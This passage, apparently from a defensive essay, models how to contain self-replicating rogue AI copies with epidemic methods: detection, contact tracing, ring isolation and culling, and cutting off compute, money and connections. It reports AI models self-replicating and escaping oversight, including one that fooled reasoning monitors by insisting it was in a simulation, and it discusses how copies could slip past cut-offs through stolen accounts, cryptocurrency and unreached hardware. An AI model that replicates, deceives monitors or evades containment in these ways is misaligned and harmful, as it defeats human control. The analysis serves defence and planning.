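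A delay of seven months is much longer than the three days in the example above. It is also worrying because the company had a transcript of what the model did, which defenders would not have for a copy on a stolen server. However, nobody had been searching for such incidents. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found the first three within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. The long delays therefore reflect a lack of active searching more than the difficulty of finding the activity, much as Nigeria's clinics had reported only one smallpox case in twenty.

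### False alarms

Active searching would at first produce mostly false alarms, because rogue copies would be very rare among ordinary computers. Suppose that 100 of a million servers run a copy, and that a test detects 95% of infected servers and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The test would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. If an analyst needs half an hour for each, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours, and a fast replicator would have spread much further by then. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of clean servers.

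A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first test's. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. Checking GPU use twice would help much less, since an unannounced but legitimate job would trigger both tests.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search and scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Reviewing these at one minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, but Claude reviewed them instead. The search identified the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs, and found no others as serious.

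The result is reassuring only to the extent that the search was sensitive. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Reviewers based on language models can also make systematic mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious of the three incidents first disclosed, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Other new monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

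### Tracing contacts

Each copy that defenders find can lead them to others. In contact tracing, health workers ask a patient whom they have met, then watch or quarantine those people. Fraser and colleagues calculated that where isolation is more than 90% effective, tracing can reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four. Tracing adds little when very little transmission happens before or without symptoms, because isolation alone is enough. It also adds little when that share is very high, because the two measures together miss too much transmission.

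The contacts of an AI copy include the machine it came from, the hosts it has connected to and the accounts it has used. Suppose each copy stays hidden for three days and starts others at a steady rate during that time. When responders find it, its offspring are a day and a half old on average. Tracing the offspring immediately therefore halves the average age at which responders remove them.

Tracing has to start from a copy that somebody has found, and simple calculations can leave this out. Fraser and colleagues first treated isolation and tracing as independent, but their simulations showed that this overestimated the benefit, sometimes substantially. If responders miss 10% of copies, they also cannot use those copies to trace their offspring.

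The work of contact tracing depends on how many contacts each case has. When Ebola reached Nigeria in 2014, health workers traced 899 contacts (Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues, 2017, *Contact tracing following outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings*). *Epidemiological profile of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria, July-September 2014* reports 20 confirmed and probable cases, so there were about 45 contacts per case. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a single model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Software could check 9,000 hosts far faster than health workers could visit 45 people, but it would need access to machines that belong to many owners.

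Tracers also need records that the copies could not alter. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents found that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, according to noze. Logs held by a network operator or a payment company are safer. Copies of an API-dependent replicator may also carry nearly identical instructions, so a model provider could search all its accounts for that text and find related copies without knowing which copy launched which.

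Tracing also makes a much smaller share of alarms false, because it directs the test at hosts that are more likely to be infected. If one in ten of the hosts a known copy has contacted also runs a copy, the same test that produced about 10,000 false alarms across a million servers would give 95 correct alarms and nine false ones among 1,000 contacted hosts. Responders could reasonably disconnect a traced host as soon as it triggers an alarm, but disconnecting every server flagged in the general search would cut off about 100 clean machines for each infected one.

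## Ring strategies and preemptive culling of hosts

If responders disconnect a traced host only when it triggers an alarm, any copy on it can spread until then. In a ring strategy, responders act earlier, on hosts that show no sign of infection. A ring is the set of hosts that a detected copy is most likely to have reached already or to reach next. Responders can protect these hosts by patching them and changing their credentials, such as passwords and access keys. They can also isolate the hosts by cutting their connections, or cull them by wiping them or powering them down before confirming an infection.

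The choice between patching, isolating and culling a host matters most if a copy of the AI has already reached it. Patching does nothing to a copy that is already there. Isolation stops the copy from spreading if the host is completely disconnected, but leaves it running. Culling removes the copy along with everything else on the machine. The best-studied example of protecting a ring is a vaccine trial during an Ebola epidemic, and the best-known cull is the slaughter of British livestock in 2001.

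### Vaccine rings around Ebola patients

In 2015, late in the West African Ebola epidemic, researchers in Guinea tested a new vaccine by vaccinating people around each patient. When a laboratory confirmed a case, a field team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. *The ring vaccination trial* (2015), which sets out the design, defines contacts as people who in the previous 21 days had lived with the patient, been visited by the patient, or touched the patient's body, clothes or linen. The contacts of contacts were neighbours, extended family and the households of high-risk contacts who lived elsewhere. Vaccinating this second group was essential because the patient's own contacts might already be incubating the virus, too late for a vaccine to help them, but it could still protect the people they would infect next.

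After closing each list, the researchers randomly assigned the ring to be vaccinated either immediately or 21 days later. Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) reported the final results in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*. The 51 immediate rings included 4,539 people, and the 47 delayed rings included 4,557. A typical ring had about 80 members, more than 80% of them contacts of contacts. The main analysis counted only cases that began ten or more days after randomisation, to allow for incubation and for the time the vaccine needs to work. There were no such cases among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately, and 16 among the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues therefore estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 100% (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%).

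The National Academies' *Assessment of Vaccine Trials* (2017) disputed that estimate because it compares people who accepted the vaccine with everyone eligible in the other group. People who refused or were away may have had a different risk of catching Ebola. Among all eligible people, there were seven cases in the immediate rings and 16 in the delayed ones. That gives an effectiveness of 65% with a confidence interval of −47% to 91%, so the trial was inconclusive by this measure. The cases also came from only four immediate rings and seven delayed ones, so chance differences in exposure could have affected the result. The review *Ebolavirus* adds that the presence of medical teams may have differed between the groups.

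All seven patients in the immediate rings were unvaccinated, and about a third of the eligible people there never received the vaccine, so the 65% figure understates the vaccine's effect on people who receive it. The National Academies concluded that the vaccine most likely gives some protection, but that its true efficacy could be quite low or even zero. More data from the trial could have narrowed that range. However, the researchers stopped randomising in July 2015 on the advice of the trial's safety board, even though the interim result had missed the preset statistical threshold.

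Later evidence supports the vaccine. *Effectiveness of rVSV-ZEBOV vaccination during the 2018–20 Ebola virus disease epidemic* (Meakin, Nsio and colleagues, 2024) used records from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vaccinated people there had an 84% lower risk of developing Ebola, according to Doctors Without Borders' *Vaccination during Ebola epidemics reduces the risk of illness by 84%* (2024). The study did not assign vaccination at random, but its result is hard to explain if the vaccine had no effect. The epidemic still reached 3,470 cases.

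Containment depends more on how many cases the rings reached in time. Guinea had 476 cases during the trial, and the researchers drew no ring around 281 of them, mostly because their teams were still training in the first two months. Only 105 patients, or 22%, came from a ring that the researchers had already listed. Rings entered the trial an average of about ten days after the first patient's symptoms began. In the rings where vaccination was delayed, 21 of the 37 recorded cases among eligible people began in the first ten days, probably too soon for even immediate vaccination to have prevented them.

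A patch works as soon as someone installs it, but like a vaccine, it comes too late for a host that already has a copy. A ring strategy for computers would therefore need to treat hosts differently depending on how close they are to the copy. Hosts that the copy has contacted may need isolation or culling, while hosts one step further away may need only new credentials and a patch.

### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

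Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. Britain confirmed an outbreak on 20 February 2001 and banned livestock movements three days later, but by then traders had moved infected sheep across much of the country. Officials slaughtered the animals on infected farms and on farms known to have had dangerous contact with them. In late March the government added a contiguous cull, which extended the slaughter to every neighbouring farm, whether or not the animals there looked sick. The target was to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours.

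Epidemic models strongly influenced that decision. *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson, 2001) estimated how far infection travelled between farms before and after the movement ban. It predicted that faster slaughter on infected farms would slow the epidemic, but that rapid control would also require ring culling or ring vaccination, and that culling would work better than vaccination. *Dynamics of the 2001 UK foot and mouth epidemic* (Keeling, Woolhouse and colleagues, 2001) simulated individual farms, including their locations and livestock. In this model, infection mostly spread over short distances but occasionally over long ones.

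The disease was gone by autumn. Officials had confirmed infection on 2,026 farms and also slaughtered animals on roughly 8,000 others. By the official count, more than six million animals died. Over two million of these were killed for welfare reasons, often because movement restrictions had left them without food or space.

Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put the toll at about ten million animals and argued that the contiguous cull had been unnecessary. In their view, nobody had properly validated the models, and new infections were already falling before the cull could have had much effect. They thought the traditional method, finding infected farms quickly and slaughtering the animals there and on farms with known contacts, would have been enough.

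Modellers replied with further simulations. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, found that a contiguous cull reduced the total number of farms that lost their animals, because the infections it prevented would have led to still more slaughter. This held even though officials in 2001 had generally culled the neighbours at lowest risk first. The best ring size depended on the reproduction number and on how far infection travelled.

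The timing is good evidence that the contiguous cull did not turn the epidemic around. It does not show whether the decline would have been as fast without the cull, and no region served as a control group. The modellers' answer depends on assumptions about how infection spread between neighbouring farms, and the critics dispute those assumptions. Slaughtering healthy-looking animals also made the question harder to answer, because nobody could observe how many would have fallen ill.

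### Distance as reachability

Rings of neighbouring farms made some sense because, after the movement ban, infection mostly travelled short distances. Physical distance has almost no effect on which host an AI copies itself to next. In the chain that Air and colleagues ran from Canada to three other countries, a ring around the first data centre would have missed all three later hosts, even if it had covered all of Canada. The researchers had rented the American and Finnish machines from the same company, so a ring based on the provider would have linked two hosts on different continents. The researchers chose the locations, so the chain does not show where a rogue copy would go if it could choose.

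Distance in a computing ring has to mean reachability, or how easily a copy on one host could start a copy on another. Several kinds of link can make a host reachable:

| Link to the infected host | Where responders could look | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | Login records, password managers | Reused passwords that nobody recorded |
| Network connection | Firewall logs, traffic records | Connections that are rarely active |
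| Same software image or weakness | Software inventories, vulnerability scans | Machines missing from the inventory |
| Same account | The cloud provider's activity logs | Other accounts opened under false names |
| Same payer | Billing records | Payments through intermediaries |

A software image is a template from which an organisation sets up many identical machines, so a method that works on one will probably work on all. The last two rows matter most for copies that rent their hosts. Two servers with no network connection and different software are still close neighbours if the same stolen bank card pays for both.

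These links can also change over time. Takashita distinguishes the connections between two parts of a network at one moment from all the connections that appear between them over a period. In a simulated network of 16,384 machines whose connections rotated on a schedule, the two halves had no connection between them 93% of the time, but a defender would have to block 8,192 connections to keep them apart permanently. If all the connections between the halves occur in one of T time steps, a defender who watches w of those steps has a w/T chance of seeing them. A backup system that connects to a server once a week therefore has a one in seven chance of appearing in a single day's traffic records.

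The simulated network is an extreme design. Takashita also compared single snapshots of the internet's large-scale structure with all the links that appeared over two years, and the gap was a factor of 1.5 to 2 after allowing for growth. The gap can be much larger in data centres, some of which use rotating connections. Responders can reduce the problem by checking which connections the system's settings permit as well as which ones the logs recorded. In Takashita's test on a trading application, a check of permitted paths found all eight planted holes, while the existing list of forbidden commands caught two. The test was small, and Takashita ran it alone on his own software, but it supports including a host that a copy could have reached even if no log shows that it did.

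### Finding the ring in the logs

Responders would start from the infected host and estimate the earliest time the copy could have arrived. They would list every login, connection and file transfer from that host since that time, and every credential stored on it. The ring would include the machines contacted and any others that accept those credentials. Logins to the host and downloads onto it may also reveal where the copy came from, so the ring would include possible sources too.

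In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the target's records could show each step from the break-in to the transfer of the weights. But in a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own host. A search for large transfers between hosts would miss those copies, but the target's download records could still reveal them.

The number of tiers a ring needs is roughly the copy's age divided by the generation time. Suppose each host has usable links to 15 others and a generation takes 50 minutes. If responders find a copy 100 minutes after it started, they need two tiers, or up to 240 hosts. At 150 minutes they need three tiers, or up to 3,615 hosts. The actual numbers are lower because links within one company often lead to the same machines. The organisers of the Ebola trial allowed for similar overlap by drawing a new ring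 around a second patient only if at least 60% of that patient's contacts were not already on a list.

A ring can leave out some reachable hosts. Responders can rank hosts by the strength of their link to a compromised machine and treat those most likely to be compromised first. A server that accepted a stolen password an hour ago should come before one that only runs the same software. The British cull, by contrast, often did not start with the neighbouring farms at greatest risk.

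### How complete a ring has to be

Suppose that R is 3 if nobody intervenes. Rings must then stop more than two thirds of new copies before they reproduce. The share they stop is the product of the share that tracers locate, t, and the share of those that responders reach in time, s. The reproduction number becomes

R = 3 × (1 − ts)

For a replicator with an R0 of 3, if tracers locate 80% of new copies and responders reach 80% of those in time, rings stop 64%. R is then 1.08, so the population continues to grow even though the response is quite good at both tasks. At 85% for both, rings stop 72% and R falls to 0.83. Rings this effective could contain a replicator with an R0 of up to 3.6. These results are consistent with simulation studies cited in *The ring vaccination trial*, which suggest that ring vaccination can contain diseases with relatively low reproduction numbers, such as Ebola,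 whose R0 is between 1 and 3.

The harm to uninfected machines also depends heavily on these shares. Suppose 50 copies exist when the response begins, and each ring contains 200 machines that belong to no other ring. Suppose also that responders eventually find every copy that reproduces and cull the whole ring around it.

| Located / reached in time | R | Number of rings | Machines culled |
|---|---|---|---|
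| 80% / 80% | 1.08 | 724 in the first ten generations, and still rising | 145,000 |
| 85% / 85% | 0.83 | 299 | 60,000 |
| 90% / 90% | 0.57 | 116 | 23,000 |

At 85%, the outbreak produces about 950 copies in all, and nearly 99% of the machines that responders cull are clean. The moderately better response in the last row loses less than half as many machines, while the slightly worse one in the first row loses far more and never ends the outbreak. The modellers reasoned the same way when they claimed that a wider cull in 2001 could leave more farms with their animals.

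Responders could wipe fewer clean machines by testing each host and culling only those that trigger an alarm. The test in the earlier example detects 95% of infected hosts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If responders reach 85% of copies in time, testing first raises R to 0.94, since the test misses some copies. The outbreak then produces about 2,600 copies instead of 950, but responders wipe only about 1,700 clean machines instead of 59,000. Most owners would probably prefer that exchange. But it works only if testing takes almost no time. If the delay reduces the share of copies that responders reach in time from 85% to 80%, R rises to 1.06 and the outbreak never ends.

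How quickly responders can act also depends on who makes the decisions. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend preparing rapid, flexible containment measures, and warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If a generation takes 50 minutes, responders would need to agree in advance on what evidence justifies a ring and which hosts they may cull, and would need the legal power to act on machines they don't own.

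### When culling beats isolation

If isolation is complete, culling the host does not reduce spread any further. Isolation is easier to reverse, because reconnecting a clean machine takes minutes and makes everything on it available again. The case for culling therefore depends on how often isolation fails and how much more the operator loses by wiping a machine than by isolating it.

In the 85% example, about 2.5 of the 200 hosts in a ring run a copy, so an average host has a 1.3% chance of being infected. A copy that escapes leads to about 18 further copies before the outbreak ends. If isolation fails on one infected host in ten, culling an average host instead of isolating it prevents about 0.02 further copies (0.013 × 0.1 × 18). Culling is then worthwhile only if the damage from one copy is over 40 times the additional cost of wiping a machine. A host that has triggered an alarm has about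 a 55% chance of being infected, so culling it prevents about one further copy and is worthwhile if the damage from one copy exceeds the additional cost. In most cases, responders should isolate the ring and cull the hosts that trigger alarms.

Culling a host that has triggered no alarm can still make sense where hosts are easy to replace. A company that runs hundreds of identical cloud servers from one software image can replace them all within minutes, with little loss if the data are stored elsewhere. Responders must first make sure the image is clean and fix the weakness the AI exploited, or the new servers will be as vulnerable as the old ones.

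Culling can also make sense where isolation is unreliable. A copy with administrator control may be able to undo a block that runs on the host itself, so responders have to cut the connection from equipment the copy does not control. Complete isolation disables an API-dependent copy at once, but a weight replicator continues to run. If responders isolate a whole office network instead of each machine, a weight replicator can still spread within that network.

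An isolated host can also start a new outbreak when its owner reconnects it. Takashita listed six channels through which one coding agent could continue its work after a reset, none of which was the network. Saved files and scheduled tasks would also survive a network cut. Responders therefore still have to inspect or wipe an isolated host before it returns to service. Isolation gives them time to choose which machines need this.

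### What speaks against culling

Wiping a machine destroys the evidence on it, including records of where the copy went next. Powering it down erases its memory, which may hold the copy's instructions and the credentials it was using. If losing this evidence reduced the share of new copies that tracers locate from 85% to 75%, R would rise from 0.83 to 1.09, so a cull meant to speed up the response could cause it to fail. Responders can avoid much of the loss by isolating a host and copying its memory and disk before they wipe it. Cloud companies can usually copy a virtual machine's disk quickly, but copying thousands of office computers would take much longer.

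Some machines are too important to cull on suspicion. Shutting down a hospital's patient records or a utility's control system could do more harm than a copy that might be there. Responders could restrict such a machine's connections to the few it needs and watch those closely. But the replicator could survive on any exempt machine, and the 85% response can work with only a few exemptions. It stops 72% of new copies and needs to stop 67%. If about 8% of the copies it would have stopped were on exempt machines and continued to spread, R would return to 1.

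Owners who hide infections have the same effect on R. A company that reports a copy may lose 200 machines, most of them clean, and cause similar losses for its customers and suppliers, so it has a strong reason to clean up quietly. Tracers then don't get the logs they need to find the next hosts. The British government compensated farmers for slaughtered animals, and similar payments for wiped machines would make reporting less costly. Culling fewer clean machines would also give owners less reason to hide infections.

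Finally, even a perfect cull cannot stop copies that are already outside the ring. In the 85% example, tracers miss 15% of new copies, and those copies cause over half of the remaining spread. Culling every located copy in time would lower R to 0.45, which is enough to end the outbreak. With an R0 of 7, however, the missed 15% alone would keep R at 1.05, however fast responders culled the rest. Against such a replicator, responders would also need measures that work without locating each copy, such as a provider shutting off every account that shows the same pattern of use.

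## Cutting off compute, money and connections

A provider can close every account that shows the same pattern of use without knowing where each copy of a rogue AI is. Public health has long relied on measures that work without finding every case. Source control stops the supply of an infection, as when a city cleans its drinking water to prevent cholera. Vector control reduces the number of carriers that spread a disease between people. In the simplest models of malaria, halving the number of mosquitoes halves R for every patient, including those no doctor has seen. A rogue AI similarly depends on computing power, money and network connections.

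These measures matter most where tracing misses many copies. In the earlier example with an R0 of 7, the copies that tracers missed were enough to keep R at 1.05. If defenders also halved the number of new copies that each copy could start, R would fall to about 0.5, because the limit would apply to the missed copies too.

### The argument from concentration

The case for cutting off compute rests on three claims:

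1. Capable models need scarce hardware.
2. A few cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, hold most of it.
3. Those companies can identify their customers and stop what they run.

If all three hold, a handful of companies could bring R below 1 by refusing to serve rogue copies.

A few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. All but Meta are major cloud companies.

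Cloud spending is a little more dispersed. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy Research Group figures that give Amazon 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share is 61%, down from 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. These figures cover all cloud services, of which AI makes up about a third. Control of the hardware may be more concentrated than these market shares, since Anthropic rents almost all of its computing power from larger firms.

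If a company's refusal makes its machines immune, the formula for immune hosts gives the highest R0 that a group of companies could control:

| Companies that refuse rogue copies | Share they close off | Highest R0 they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 61% of cloud spending | 2.6 |
| The same three with Oracle, Alibaba, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Anthropic | 76% of cloud spending | 4.2 |
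| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of AI computing power | 3.4 |

These limits are optimistic because they assume that the companies recognise every rogue customer and that refused copies don't apply elsewhere. If the five companies in the last row recognised only 80% of rogue customers, the highest R0 they could control would fall from 3.4 to 2.3. Suppose instead that the five refuse every copy, but each application has only a 71% chance of reaching one of them. A copy that applies four times then has a 75% chance of finding a seller outside the five, so the refusals reduce R by only a quarter.

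Enough hardware would also remain for a large rogue population. If Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the total, companies outside the five own nearly 6 million. At two H100s per copy, that is enough to run almost 3 million copies of the largest Qwen model used by Air and colleagues. Most of those chips are in use for other work, but a rogue population could persist on a tiny fraction of them.

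Refusals by the largest sellers might still slow the spread by raising prices, since smaller sellers have limited capacity and could charge more. In the earlier example of a copy that rents its host, a 25% rise in running costs cut R from 2 to 1, but a copy that earns far more than it spends would pay the higher price and keep running.

### What cloud companies have to know about their customers

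Cloud companies can stop a workload once they have identified it. Tencent, for example, could trace the zoo agents, but only after outside researchers had found them. Recognising a rogue customer in advance is harder, and the law so far requires little that would help.

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, the companies would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted.

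A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by renting the chips remotely in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers. If the data centre won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

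The rule would catch few rogue copies, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters. A copy that hides behind a British shell company would pass. The threshold is also far too high. The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough to run 380 copies of the largest Qwen model.

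The rule could still help investigators. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), suppliers and data centres may need to find out about their customers' customers. Rogue copies could easily hide among those indirect customers, since a company that rents chips to a reseller doesn't normally see who rents from the reseller. But better records would only help investigators find a customer after somebody had become suspicious.

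### How a cut-off affects each kind of replicator

Replicators that depend on an API are the easiest to cut off until they switch to open-weight models, which they can run on captured machines or rent from many hosts. After the switch, whether the population survives depends on how well the open models replicate.

The success rates that Air and colleagues measured (81% for Claude Opus 4.6, 33% and 19% for the two Qwen models) allow a rough estimate. Suppose a population using Claude has an R of 3, R is proportional to these rates, and nothing else changes when the copies switch models. R would then fall to about 1.2 with the better Qwen model and 0.7 with the other. By this estimate, a cut-off in 2026 might or might not bring R below 1, and it will become less effective as open models improve. Open models may already be good enough to keep R above 1, because an API-dependent copy doesn't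 have to move any weights, which makes its task easier than the one in the experiment.

Model providers can't stop large weight replicators by cutting them off, but these replicators need data-centre chips, so hardware owners have more power over them. However, many of those owners are not cloud companies. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate that companies ran 36% of all workloads in the cloud in 2025 and an equal share on their own premises. The estimate covers ordinary software as well as AI, but it shows how much computing cloud companies can't stop.

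The effect of closing the rental market therefore depends on how copies spread. In the earlier example, each copy started 0.7 others by break-in and 0.6 by renting, so ending all rentals would lower R from 1.3 to 0.7 and the population would die out. If break-ins alone produced 1.1 new copies per copy, the population would keep growing.

If small weight replicators could run on consumer devices, as Anthropic expects, they would escape both kinds of cut-off. No company rents out a household's TV box, and its owner may not know it is running anything unusual. Governments could ban the sale of devices with open debugging interfaces, but existing ones would stay in use until their owners replaced them. The Brain virus similarly took years to decline.

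Internet providers could act sooner by blocking the connections that infected devices use to communicate. They would have to tell this traffic apart from a household's normal use, and devices in the same home could still reach one another.

### Cutting off money

A population that pays for its hosts is also vulnerable when it receives money and when it spends it. Banks and card companies can freeze accounts, reverse payments and report suspicious customers. These measures can work even if nobody knows which servers the money pays for. In the earlier example, a 17% fall in income was enough to stop growth.

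Cryptocurrency removes some of these controls. A copy can create any number of digital wallets without showing identification, and no bank holds the money. Issuers of some dollar-pegged tokens can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin. The copy must still find someone who will sell it computing power for coins. If it has to change the coins into ordinary money first, it needs an exchange, and most large exchanges check their customers' identities. An intermediary willing to skip the check would charge for the risk. A 17% fee would have the same effect as the fall in income described above.

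This pressure disappears if enough compute sellers accept cryptocurrency directly. It also has little effect on copies with small expenses. A copy that uses its model through an API can run on the free servers that some hosting companies offer to new customers, so it only has to pay for API access. A copy that breaks into computers and runs its own weights on them may need no money at all.

### Stolen accounts and lax jurisdictions

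Identity checks fail against a stolen account, because a real customer opened it. The customer's bank card works and the company's name is genuine.

Defenders can check behaviour as well as identity. A copy that ran on two H100s for a month would add between $3,600 and $5,800 to somebody's bill. A small business would notice this, but a large AI company probably wouldn't. A default spending limit of $100 a day would stop such a copy on its first day, and the cloud company wouldn't have to judge who the customer is. Customers who need more could ask for a higher limit, and the cloud company could then phone the account's owner to check.

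Another objection is that demand will move to countries whose companies don't take part. The US government already worries about chips moving this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert chips.

Demand can shift elsewhere only as far as the hardware there allows. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies, which an American cut-off would not bind, own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. It cites a very uncertain estimate that over 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled to China in 2024. Those chips would make up less than 1% of the world total, but they could run about 50,000 copies of a rogue AI at two chips each. A cut-off could therefore keep the population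 far smaller than it would otherwise be without ending it. The chips beyond its reach could serve as what epidemiologists call a reservoir, a refuge from which a disease can return.

A population with a reservoir recovers when efforts to suppress it stop. In January 2021, police from eight countries made arrests and seized servers that controlled Emotet, a malicious program that criminals used to break into companies. Emotet was spreading again within the year.

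### Paying customers and shared weaknesses

The costs of a broad shut-off would fall mostly on people who had nothing to do with the outbreak. TelecomTV reports that Amazon's cloud business earned $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $500 million a day. Amazon would lose that much by switching it off for a day, and its customers could lose far more. Even if Amazon wrongly suspended only 1% of the business, it would lose about $5 million a day and the trust of the customers affected. A company that expects such losses will hesitate, and when a generation takes 50 minutes, a delay of a few hours gives the AI time for several more generations.

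Cloud companies could reduce the damage by blocking growth before shutting down anything already running. If they refused all new accounts and all requests for additional GPUs for a few days, existing customers could continue their work, but AI copies that rent their hosts could not start more copies there. The freeze would still hurt new businesses and customers who suddenly needed more capacity. It would also only slow copies with access to stolen accounts, since they could use any spare capacity those accounts already had.

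Concentration also creates a danger. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture. A flaw in an operating system that nearly everyone uses exposes them all to the same attack, just as one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single variety of crop. Geer and his colleagues wanted governments and companies to use a greater variety of software.

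The same concern applies to the large cloud companies. An AI that gained administrator access to Amazon's or Google's systems could run copies of itself on hardware that no ordinary customer could afford, and might disable the controls meant to stop it. If the market were divided among more companies, a single breach would expose less, but more companies would have to agree to a cut-off. A large company can avoid part of this trade-off by dividing its own systems so that no single set of credentials opens them all, and by keeping its emergency controls separate from the systems they shut down.

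### Shutting down the internet

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider much wider cuts. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines three options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Two of them, a global internet shutdown and nuclear electromagnetic pulses, would attack the infrastructure that the AI's copies depend on. The third would use defensive AI.

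Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet:

| Method | What it would require | How an AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks | Control of nearly all these companies at once, though most are probably outside the US | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| Operators shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them with headquarters in the US | Use the numerical addresses directly |
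| Workers disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Use satellites, domestic connections and private cables |

Withdrawing routes would probably make most of the internet unreachable, but Vermeer doubts that it would stop a highly capable AI from finding other paths. The domain name system seems the easier target, since the three foreign operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers store copies of the root records, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day. Domain names also exist mainly for human convenience, so losing them might hardly affect an AI.

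According to Vermeer, complete physical disconnection is impossible quickly enough to be useful. More than 1,000 exchange points connect at least two networks, and companies have built or planned over 600 undersea cables. A small number of sites carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. The AI could still communicate, but more slowly. This might seriously hinder a large weight replicator but hardly affect an API-dependent one.

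Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would at best contain the AI, and that people would have to eradicate it by other means while unable to coordinate over the internet. A shutdown lowers the reproduction number, R, by reducing contacts, but it does not remove any copies, so a shutdown alone would have to last until the existing copies stopped running. Even if no new copies started anywhere, a million copies that each lasted ten days on average would take about 138 days to dwindle to one. Few societies could go that long without the internet, on which financial systems, public safety and much of industry depend. Local spread would make the wait longer, and restoring the connections early would return R to its old value.

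### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon could be exploded high above the Earth to destroy the electronics that a rogue AI runs on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components connected to it.

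Each detonation would produce a field above 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

The option is viable only if four assumptions hold. The pulses must do enough damage to the electronics, and the United States must have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them. The attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts humanity's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers must not mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

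The first assumption is doubtful for data centres. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The power grid may be more vulnerable, but people need it too. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions could hold, especially for a global attack. If authorities know which data centres the AI is using, he thinks it would be better to cut their power.

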